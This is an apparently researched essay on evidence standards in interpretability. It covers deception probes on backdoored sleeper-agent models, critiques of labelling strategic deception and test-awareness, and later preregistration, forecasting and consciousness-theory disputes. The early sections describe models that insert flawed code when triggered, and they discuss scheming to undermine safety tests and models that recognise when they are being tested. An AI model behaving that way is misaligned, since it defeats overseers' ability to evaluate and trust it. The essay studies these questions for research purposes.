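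Other checks made the result look less specific to deception. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Picking that direction required already knowing which prompts triggered misbehaviour, but its success suggests that the difference between the two kinds of prompt was very large.

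Anthropic's researchers found that in the middle layers of their sleeper-agent models, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts that would trigger misbehaviour from those that wouldn't. The same direction hardly separated other questions by year, so it appeared to represent the coming misbehaviour rather than the date. The researchers warned that this strong signal might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process". They also wrote that their sleeper-agent research provides "little information about what deceptively aligned models might look like if they arose naturally".

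### A reflex, a role or a lie

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask whether sleeper agents engage in strategic deception, which the three Google DeepMind researchers define as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player's bluff fits the definition because the player bluffs to affect what the opponent believes, and would act differently if the opponent believed something else.

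The dog and the poker player may look equally deceptive until someone changes the situation. If the owner clearly doesn't believe the dog and it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a habit. A sleeper agent might likewise have learned that "2024" goes with flawed code, without representing what the user will believe. Smith and colleagues cite Anthropic's probe results as suggesting that sleeper agents act on a conditioned reflex. Anthropic had presented the same results as a promising step towards detecting deceptive models. Both readings are reasonable, because a strong internal signal before the model misbehaves could be part of either a plan to deceive or a conditioned reflex.

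Researchers also create examples of deception by giving an ordinary model a fictional situation. In one test from MASK, a set of tests for dishonesty, the model is a secret agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to make anyone believe it. A probe that separates such answers from honest ones might therefore be detecting fiction rather than deception.

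The same problem affects probes for test-awareness, which are meant to show whether a model represents its situation as a test. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet various prompts in real use. All but one, a Gemma model, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would be most likely to write a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, but it seldom gave those answers for the real prompts.

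So a model can work out from the wording that a prompt is artificial. But a probe that distinguishes test prompts from real ones could rely on the same wording, such as an elaborate persona or a dramatic setting, even if the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested. Garg's floor would be a useful check here. Smith and colleagues add that their question may have prompted the models to consider whether the situation was real, so the answers don't show that the models represented it as artificial beforehand.

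Some apparent lies may not contradict anything the model believes at the time. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept that identity even after the researchers told it to stop role-playing. The same instruction almost always ended the roles in MASK. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in the practical sense that attributing this belief to it best predicts its behaviour. If so, a deception probe should not flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen, even though a researcher who compared the claim with the truth would label it a lie.

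Beliefs are easier to identify in animals than in language models, because we usually know roughly what an animal wants and can infer what it believes from what it does. We are uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in models that take actions with tools, because an action can contradict what the model says.

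They consider several ways around the labelling problem. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still need to establish what it believes and whether it is role-playing. They could use models that state an intention to deceive in their written reasoning. This gives clear labels for current models, but a detector tested only on such cases might be responding to the stated intention. They could also train false beliefs into a model, but would then need to check that it really holds them.

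A detector developed on simple examples may still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, and they think the difficulties can be overcome. Their objection is that nobody has enough clear examples of strategic deception to test it. For a high probe score to count as detecting strategic deception, researchers would have to agree beforehand on conditions such as these:

- The model's misleading behaviour changes appropriately when the beliefs of the person it might mislead change.
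- In that same context, other evidence indicates that the model believes its statement is false and treats the situation as real.
- The probe gives these cases higher scores than honest mistakes, fiction and trained reflexes, and does better than a classifier that sees only the wording.

### Why the probe results don't settle whether training produces scheming

Scheming means using strategic deception to undermine safety tests and other controls. To support the claim that ordinary training produces it, a finding would have to meet all the conditions above in a model that nobody had trained or instructed to deceive, and the deception would have to serve that purpose. Anthropic's sleeper agents can't meet this requirement, because Anthropic put the misbehaviour there. Let $T$ be the claim that ordinary training produces scheming and $E$ the probe's score of 99.3%. The score depends on what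 the special training did to these models, so there is no obvious reason for $T$ to make it more or less likely:

$$\frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)} \approx 1.$$

The experiment can't settle the dispute between people who expect scheming and sceptics, because neither the score nor the artificial training is evidence about whether scheming occurs. It is better evidence about whether a simple probe can detect this kind of misbehaviour once it exists.

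In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. They also cited studies in which models showed early signs of being able to scheme, and in which existing training methods failed to eliminate scheming. Their own argument is about how to label examples, so it doesn't count against the theory.

A probe finding nothing would not count for much either. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect this, but the program might have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because each one results from its search through possible moves. If a model arrived at deceptive actions in a similar way, it could deceive people regularly without any common "deception"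 signal for a probe to find.

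## Preregistration in interpretability research

Researchers had not agreed what would count as planning before they examined the Sokoban network's internals, or what would count as strategic deception before they built probes for it. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, measurements and decision rules before they see the data.

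*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for stricter standards with a dispute about arithmetic in small neural networks. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same kind of network, and a third paper later found both partly right.

### Two explanations of one kind of network

The networks learned to multiply in a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The group in the main experiments, $S_5$, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The product $xy$ is the rearrangement that results from doing $y$ and then $x$. The network receives labels for $x$ and $y$ and has to output the label for $xy$.

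Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. On their account the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. It scores each possible answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$, where $z^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $z$.

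The trace is largest when $z = xy$. In the standard representation of $S_5$, the trace equals the number of objects that $z$ and $xy$ send to the same place, minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and a wrong one scores at most 2.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that held the standard representation of $xy$ raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

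Stander and others gave a different explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). On their account, each neuron is tied to a set of elements, such as the 24 rearrangements that send object 2 to place 4. The neuron's two inputs cancel if $xy$ belongs to the set. Otherwise the neuron can fire, and it then boosts the answers outside the set. Every neuron that fires therefore boosts the right answer, while each wrong answer misses some of the boosts. They describe a process of elimination, without reference to matrices.

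Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly, but that neither had a precise account of how the neurons work together. For the standard representation of $S_5$, their own account reduces to something fairly simple. The network gives each of the five places $k$ a number $n_k$, and it has a neuron for every pair of an object $j$ and a place $i$. Apart from scaling, the neuron's activation is

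$$h_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; n_{x^{-1}(i)} - n_{y(j)}\right).$$

Here $y(j)$ is the place where $y$ puts object $j$, and $x^{-1}(i)$ is the place from which $x$ moves things to $i$. If $xy$ sends $j$ to $i$, these are the same place, so the difference is zero and the neuron stays silent. The score of an answer $z$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} u_{ij}(z)\, h_{ij}, \qquad u_{ij}(z) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } z \text{ sends } j \text{ to } i \\ \tfrac{1}{4} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

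Every neuron that could lower the right answer's score is inactive, so that score only rises. As long as the five numbers differ, at least one active neuron lowers the score of each wrong answer. The inactive neurons are the ones in the elimination explanation. As Chughtai and colleagues had found, $n_{x^{-1}(i)}$ and $n_{y(j)}$ are weighted sums of the entries of $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.

To check how much they had understood, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without testing every input. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation. The elimination account gave no useful guarantee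 for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat that as strong evidence against the account, since someone might find a better way to turn it into a program.

They also repeated the causal interventions that Stander and others had offered in support of their account, this time on a network for which the account can't be true. The results went in the same direction. If an intervention gives much the same result whether or not an explanation is true, that result has a likelihood ratio near 1, however large the effect. Had the original plan required the researchers to state what the intervention would show if the account were false, somebody might have noticed this problem before running it.

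Preregistration wouldn't have produced the third explanation, which came from finding structure that both earlier papers had overlooked. Lan and colleagues instead respond to the dispute by calling for a public platform where people can attach replications, criticisms and failed results to a paper at any time, and for guidelines based on those discussions.

### What the networks said about convergence

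Chughtai and colleagues chose the task to test an older theory, the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, findings from small networks should carry over to large ones.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguished a strong version of the universality hypothesis, in which similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits, from a weak version, in which networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They examined networks of two designs on seven mathematical groups and concluded that all of them used the same matrix-based algorithm. But 50 networks trained on the group $S_5$, which differed only in their random starting points, did not all learn the same representations, or even the same number of them. The researchers took this as evidence for the weak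 version and against the strong one. Readers can cite the shared algorithm as support for universality or the differing representations as evidence against it.

The paper is unusually open about expectations that failed. The researchers had "naively" thought that networks would prefer representations with fewer dimensions. For $S_5$, they expected the networks to learn no representations above four dimensions and to choose arbitrarily between the two that have exactly four. Instead, the networks often learned five-dimensional representations and clearly preferred one of the two four-dimensional ones.

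Wu and colleagues later explained the preference. A complete circuit for the favoured representation needs at least 25 neurons, and one for the other needs at least 100. The order of all the representations is the same whether they are ranked by the size of the set of vectors underlying such a circuit or by how often networks learned them. This explanation came after the frequencies had been published, but the sizes follow from the mathematics of the group, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the frequencies.

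So the choice is less arbitrary than it looked in 2023. The strong version is still doubtful, because networks trained in the same way learned different sets of representations, and 45 of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks departed from the proposed circuit in ways the researchers could identify.

### What a registration has to fix

A drug trial's registration specifies the patients, the dose and the outcome. In an interpretability study, researchers make different choices that can turn a failure into a success, and the earlier cases include examples of almost all of them.

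| What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Target and labels | In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed for "black" and "white" but succeeded for "mine" and "theirs" |
| Layers | The best score from dozens of layers will look better than a score from one layer chosen beforehand |
| Type of probe | A nonlinear probe can compute an answer that the network doesn't represent |
| Baseline | The features that define the floor can make the same score look strong or weak |
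| Intervention | Researchers can adjust the place and size of an edit until the output changes |
| Threshold | Without one, 70% can count as high or low |
| Refuting result | A missed threshold invites excuses unless the team has said what it would accept as counting against the theory |
| What the team has already seen | A prediction about a network that the team has already examined may just describe it |

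A preregistration plan should also state what the team will conclude from each possible result. Otherwise, even if the plan sets a threshold for a probe, someone can still decide after seeing the results what "world model" means.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how detailed such a plan can be. Shan tests whether a 7-billion-parameter language model carries an operation over from one kind of symbol to another. He or she recorded the model's activations when it had to give the number before 3 and when it had to give the number after 3, and subtracted one set from the other. If the operation carries over, adding this difference to the activations on a prompt that asks for the letter after "i" should push the answer from "j" towards "h".

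This test had 36 versions, with different wordings, symbols and operations. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false success, at least one would pass by luck about 84% of the time. Shan fixed all 36 in advance, along with a correction for running that many tests and a rule for choosing the layers. To count as a success, an effect had to be larger than the effects of a wrong operation and of 32 random directions of the same length. Under the plan, Shan also set aside a second batch of data and did not open it until work on the first was finished.

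Five of the 36 versions passed on the first batch, and only one of those passed on the second. Without the second batch, Shan could have reported five successes. In the preprint, Shan limits the claim to the version that passed both, in one model at two layers.

### A record that includes the failures

In *Natural Ungrokking*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Li and Sreedhar (2026) published a complete record of how their predictions turned out. They studied a small language model that learns a rule during training and then loses it. Under this rule, the model should continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". It did so on 94% of such items by step 925 of training but on almost none by step 3,500, although its training text still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar argue that the more frequent pattern of writing "he" displaces the rule,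 and that a rule's frequency in the training text determines whether the model retains it.

They registered 42 predictions that they have since checked. For some groups of predictions they also registered a falsifier, a result they would accept as refuting the idea behind the group.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
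| Which rules survive | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Other groups' public models | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Theory of the critical frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Mechanism of the loss | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
| Restoring a lost rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
| Removing a rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Removing a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
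| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 triggered |

A prediction was unscoreable if the measurement failed a check set beforehand, or if an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities. Researchers could use a category like this to hide failures, but here it also excluded a success. In one experiment, Li and Sreedhar turned some of the evidence for the rule into evidence against it, and the rule disappeared in all three runs, as they had predicted. They did not count this result because the edit had also harmed unrelated abilities in two of the runs.

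The preregistration record changes how one reads the paper's main claim, that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore. Li and Sreedhar had predicted the destruction, but their prediction about restoration failed. They added supporting sentences at up to three times the density that maintains the rule in another set of texts, and the rule never properly came back, which met their criterion for falsifying this part of the study. The difficulty of restoring a rule may well be real, but it should be credited as a discovery rather than a confirmed prediction. Without the record, a reader might have assumed that Li and Sreedhar had expected the asymmetry.

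A registered hypothesis can still be too vague to fail, as several questions in the maze questionnaire showed. Li and Sreedhar's theory of the critical frequency, which was meant to predict the boundary between surviving and lost rules, has a milder form of the problem. Both of its registered predictions failed, but the criterion for falsifying it was not met because it required an extreme result, in which the two rules with the least support survived and the two with the most were lost. Li and Sreedhar write that the "qualitative account survives". They also found that their registered method of counting had missed much of the evidence in web text, and that a simpler count fits the results better. They label the simpler count an afterthought and leave it to be tested on networks that they have trained but not yet looked at. The theory should still count as having failed its only test so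 far.

Registration can't prove that researchers hadn't already looked at the results, which is a serious weakness when the network is public, as most well-known ones are. Li and Sreedhar registered predictions about Pythia, a family of language models whose saved training stages anyone can download. They correctly predicted that smaller models would lose the rule more thoroughly, and they missed another prediction by 0.008 and reported the miss. Reporting such a narrow miss makes it more believable that they hadn't looked beforehand, but nobody else can check. They also kept the registration in their own version-control repository, where the owner can alter the dates, so a copy lodged with an independent registry would be better evidence.

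The successes are also limited in what they show about the inside of the network, because the registered measure of mechanism, the difference between the log probabilities of "she" and "he", comes from the model's output. Li and Sreedhar registered no predictions for their analyses of the model's components and activations, which they marked as exploratory or post hoc.

### Sealed data and new networks

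*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026), a single-author preprint, went further to prevent early looks at the test data. It tests whether networks trained on simulated fluid flow organize their activations around physical quantities. Modgil committed the hypotheses and analysis code before opening the test data. In the second and third of the three studies, the software would open the data only if the registration was already in place and unchanged. Modgil also recorded a hash of every trained network beforehand. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so nobody could later swap in a better-performing network unnoticed.

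Every result carries one of three tags. *Confirmatory* means Modgil fixed the rule in advance and applied it once to sealed data. *Exploratory* means the result came from data Modgil had used to develop the ideas. *Post hoc* means Modgil chose the analysis after seeing the relevant results.

The first study compared a network that had learned to predict the flow with an untrained one. The trained network had to beat the untrained one by a set margin on at least three of five quantities, including the share of the fluid's area that rotation dominates. Modgil had made that quantity compulsory before training, because networks can often estimate the others from the overall strength of the flow. The trained network met the margin on three quantities, but not on the compulsory one, where it scored 0.507 against the untrained network's 0.456. It also failed two further criteria, so the verdict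 was "not supported". Without the compulsory quantity, the verdict would have been "partially supported", but a network trained on made-up dynamics that obey no fluid physics would also have passed that looser rule.

The second study shows why it helps to train new networks for the test. Modgil predicted that a certain addition to the training objective would make enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, less prominent in a network's activations. The drop had to be at least 0.20 in both of two kinds of network. It was 0.338 in one kind but 0.149 in the other, so the hypothesis failed and the study as a whole was "partially supported". The earlier networks that had led to the hypothesis would have passed with a drop of 0.262 on the same sealed data, although they differed from the new ones only in their random starting points.

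In the third study, Modgil tried to build networks with "dials", directions in the activations that change one property of the flow without changing the others. A dial for overall strength worked in all eight trained networks. A dial for how energy divides between large and small swirls worked in three of five new networks, short of the preregistered threshold of four. Modgil had fixed the wording of each verdict in advance, so "partially supported" was not chosen afterward to soften a disappointment. Three successes in five networks are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

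The finding in the title of Modgil's paper is exploratory. A linear probe found a direction that correlated with the division of energy at 0.97 to 0.99, but pushing the activations along it barely changed the flow. This agrees with what Elazar and colleagues found when they removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT. The tags let readers see that the most quotable result was not one Modgil tested on sealed data.

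Modgil also discloses that an AI coding agent drafted the registrations for approval and wrote most of the probabilities in the prediction log. The log still shows that the predictions came before the results, but it is weaker evidence of what a human researcher expected. This matters if someone later cites it as a record of who was right.

The most common objection to preregistration is that interpretability is still too exploratory for fixed plans. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn defended qualitative research in the field in a 2024 essay, and Lan and colleagues, who want more standards, agree that a new field does well to start free-form. The Othello case supports this view, since a plan built around black and white discs would not have led Nanda to try "mine" and "theirs".

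Researchers don't have to preregister exploration. Nanda could have explored one network freely, then written down what he expected to find in a second network trained from a different starting point. Modgil did roughly this, and the three studies together took about two weeks and 70 hours of computing on a single consumer graphics card. This approach is harder with large language models, because hardly anyone can afford to train a new one to test an idea. Researchers would instead have to register predictions about models that companies haven't released yet, or about kinds of input that nobody has tried.

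### Two proposed standards

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a three-stage routine called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the claimed mechanism, register the prediction rule before the test data exist, and test it blind on new networks. They then change the networks' internals, with controls, to see whether the mechanism has the claimed effect. Finally, they check whether the claim still holds in new conditions without further tuning.

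Bugaud tested preregistered predictions on small recurrent networks, where the claimed mechanism involved internal dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. The blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, with 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall at the registered cutoff. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds. That failure rate is perhaps the most useful number, because readers would not have known about it if the paper had reported only the two hypotheses that passed. The method needs a supply of new networks, so it suits claims about a whole population of networks and is harder to apply to a claim about one particular language model.

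*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for a neighbouring field, in which researchers run behavioural experiments on language models as they would on people. The template doesn't cover activations, but most of it would carry over to interpretability research. Researchers name the exact model version, give every prompt word for word, and state which responses they will exclude and which analyses are confirmatory. If the design depends on early results, they specify in advance how those results will change it.

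The most valuable field on the form for interpretability is the one on pilot testing, where researchers have to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Someone who settled on the fifteenth version of a prompt may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen. The same applies to a probe that worked on the fifteenth layer. Vaccaro grants that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form, but argues that a dated statement makes lying riskier.

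Horton and other economists wrote in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment on a language model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number mentioned before a question sways language models' answers, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported a human-like bias, no bias or a reversed one. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because others can repeat only the version the researcher kept. Training a linear probe also costs little, and a study with dozens of layers, several kinds of probe and a choice of labels has a comparable number of versions.

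### Evidence from other sciences

Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their published results failed to replicate. In a large replication project that Vaccaro summarizes, 97% of the original studies reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications' effects were about half as large on average.

Preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than ordinary papers. Vaccaro cites several comparisons, including a 2021 study by Scheel and others on registered reports, which are papers that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before anyone knows the results. Vaccaro takes the difference as early evidence that the reforms are working.

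The difference can't be credited to preregistration alone, because researchers choose which studies to register. They may register riskier hypotheses, or replications of findings they already doubt, and such studies would produce more null results even without registration. Careful researchers may also be more likely to register and to use larger samples. With registered reports, the journal promises to publish whatever the results are, so part of the difference may come from null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. A time-stamped plan without that promise wouldn't get them published. A higher rate of null results doesn't show that the remaining positive results are true, either.

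Philosophers who deny that a theory gains support from being proposed before the evidence needn't object to preregistration, because it also lets outsiders see how many tests a team planned and which results the team would count as failures.

Interpretability researchers could get better evidence than psychologists have on whether preregistration works, because their experiments are much cheaper. A funder could take a set of similar projects, randomly assign half to register their plans, and then have another team test every claim on newly trained networks. If registration works, a larger share of the claims from the registered half should hold up.

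## Asking both sides for probabilities before the result

A preregistered plan binds the researchers who run a study, but not the people who later cite it for or against a theory. Those people have promised nothing, so they can choose an interpretation once they know the results. To bind them as well, researchers can ask people on each side of a dispute to state probabilities before anyone knows the result:

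1. Write questions about what the experiment will show. The possible answers to a question must exclude one another and cover every case, which may require an option such as "something else".
2. Name the people who will answer for each camp. They give every possible answer a probability, and the probabilities for each question add up to 1.
3. Appoint a judge from outside both camps to decide which answers came true, and agree on what would make a question void.
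4. Publish the probabilities with a date, run the experiment and score the forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If $p$ is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

$$(p - o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. If one camp gives an event a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.3, and it happens, they score $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and $0.7^2 = 0.49$. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.64 and 0.09.

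Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$. The score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p - q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on what they state, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. Exaggerating to look bold and hedging to look safe both make the expected score worse.

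When a question has more than two possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared errors for all of them. In the earlier train example, a linear probe could read the trains' positions but edits changed nothing. Camp A's four probabilities score about 1.38 and camp B's about 0.69. Someone who knew nothing about trains or networks and gave each of the four results 0.25 would have scored 0.75. The result favours B over A by 4.4 to 1, even though B's forecast was only slightly better than that person's.

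The Brier score and the likelihood ratio can rank results differently. If one camp gave an event a probability of 0.10, the other gave it 0.01, and the event happens, their Brier scores differ by 0.17, but the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1. If they had given it 0.8 and 0.3, the scores would differ by 0.45, but the ratio would be 2.7 to 1. The Brier score works well for comparing forecasters over many questions, while the ratio measures how far one result should move somebody who is undecided between two theories.

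One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose each result has a 60% chance of occurring, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 40%. The first is exactly right but still gets the worse score on a single question 40% of the time. That forecaster has the better total score about 68% of the time over 5 independent questions, about 85% over 25, and about 98% over 101.

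### Forecasts of research results

Economists have collected forecasts of this kind on a large scale. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, pointed out that people judged a new result by how surprising it was, yet nobody systematically recorded what researchers believed before the study. With such a record, researchers could compare a result with the average expert prediction instead of with the assumption of no effect. A study that found no effect would then be informative if experts had expected a large one.

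They also set up a public platform for forecasts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66. Forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the relevant field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

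In an earlier study, *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 experts to forecast how 15 treatments would affect people's effort at a task. The result for confidence was somewhat different, in that it weakly predicted accuracy, mostly among non-experts. Citations, academic rank and field again did not predict accuracy, and the experts' average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. Each side in a dispute about neural networks would therefore do better to average several members' probabilities than to rely on its most senior or most certain member.

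Forecasting results in machine learning may be harder still. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described pairs of competing methods to 25 researchers in language processing and asked which method in each pair had performed better. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. Most of the researchers had published on the topic they were judging, so experience with a topic doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. With so few pairs, the panels' accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 34% to 64%, and the task was to compare methods rather than to say what a network contains.

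Jan Betley and colleagues ran a survey much closer to interpretability in 2025, before they released *Emergent Misalignment*. They had found that language models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They showed researchers a list of their real results mixed with invented ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Because they didn't know which results were real, hindsight could not make those results look obvious. Anyone who later called the finding predictable had to explain why colleagues hadn't predicted it.

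However, "very surprising" could mean a probability of 20% to one respondent and 1% to another, so nobody can score the ratings or calculate a likelihood ratio from them. The ratings also depend on the invented entries, since outlandish ones would make the real results seem less surprising. The survey did not ask rival camps what their theories implied, so it is better evidence that the finding was unexpected than that it favours any particular theory.

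People who record their expectations may still respond unevenly to the result. The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* describes a study in which Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville collected policymakers' forecasts and then looked at how research results changed their beliefs. The policymakers were more receptive to good news than to bad news, and they ignored the uncertainty in the results.

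### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious attempt to make theorists commit to predictions before the results comes from neuroscience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that relies especially on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters think this network is mainly at the back of the brain.

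Both theories had a good deal of support from separate experiments. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 such experiments and found that it was largely possible to tell from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support.

In 2018 the leading theorists met to design experiments whose results they would predict differently, an approach that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman named adversarial collaboration. The group never found predictions that could separate workspace theory from a third family, the higher-order theories, and left that family for another project. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* in February 2023, four months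 before the team announced its first results.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results for 256 people. They looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers who favoured neither theory recorded their brain activity in three ways. For the 34 participants who were patients, the researchers used electrodes inside the skull. Both sides had agreed on criteria for passing and failing.

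| Subject | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | Mostly at the back | The prefrontal cortex is necessary | Decoders could tell faces from objects in both regions, but could read which way a face was turned reliably only at the back |
| How activity changes over time | Continues at the back for as long as the image is visible | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 at the front showed both bursts as predicted |
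| Which regions synchronize | Regions at the back, throughout the experience | The front with specialized visual regions, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither; an exploratory one fitted workspace theory better |

Integrated information theory passed the second test on rather thin evidence. Under the agreed rule, a theory passed if its predicted pattern appeared for any one feature of the image. Some electrodes tracked duration, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while the person was still looking at it. The researchers considered the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory and the missing second burst the most serious challenge to workspace theory.

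Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When they meet an inconvenient result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it. Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, said on stage that the results corroborated its overall claim, and attributed the missing synchrony to possible limits in sampling. Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of workspace theory, suspected that there was no second burst because the participants' minds had wandered. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a later reply from the workspace side, stresses that several analyses validate key predictions, including the burst after an image appears, which did occur, although the agreed prediction was for two bursts.

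The theorists had committed to pass and fail criteria, but neither side had stated how likely it thought a missing burst or missing synchrony would be, so nobody can calculate how much the results should have changed a neutral reader's view. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and called for a formal way to combine the evidence that accounts for measurement error and how central each prediction is to its theory.

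### What a failed prediction counts against

Boly and Dehaene weren't necessarily unreasonable. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, applies an older point from the philosophy of science to the dispute. A theory's core claims rarely imply a measurable result without auxiliary assumptions, such as that the electrodes are in the right places or that people keep attending to an image until it disappears. If the prediction fails, at least one of the core claims or assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

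How much a failure should hurt the core depends on how credible the auxiliary assumptions were beforehand. Suppose an observer gives a core claim $C$ a probability of 0.5 and an auxiliary assumption a probability of $a$, whether or not $C$ is true. If both are true, the predicted result is certain. Otherwise it has an even chance. The probability that the prediction fails is then

$$P(\text{fail} \mid C) = 0.5\,(1 - a), \qquad P(\text{fail} \mid \text{not } C) = 0.5.$$

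If $a$ is 0.95, a failure favours "not $C$" by 20 to 1, and an observer's confidence in the core should drop from 50% to about 5%. If $a$ is only 0.6, the ratio is 2.5 to 1 and confidence should drop to about 29%. Theorists who say after a failure that the auxiliary assumption was always doubtful are claiming that $a$ was closer to 0.6. They may be right, but if the prediction had succeeded, they would have had an incentive to call the same experiment a decisive test.

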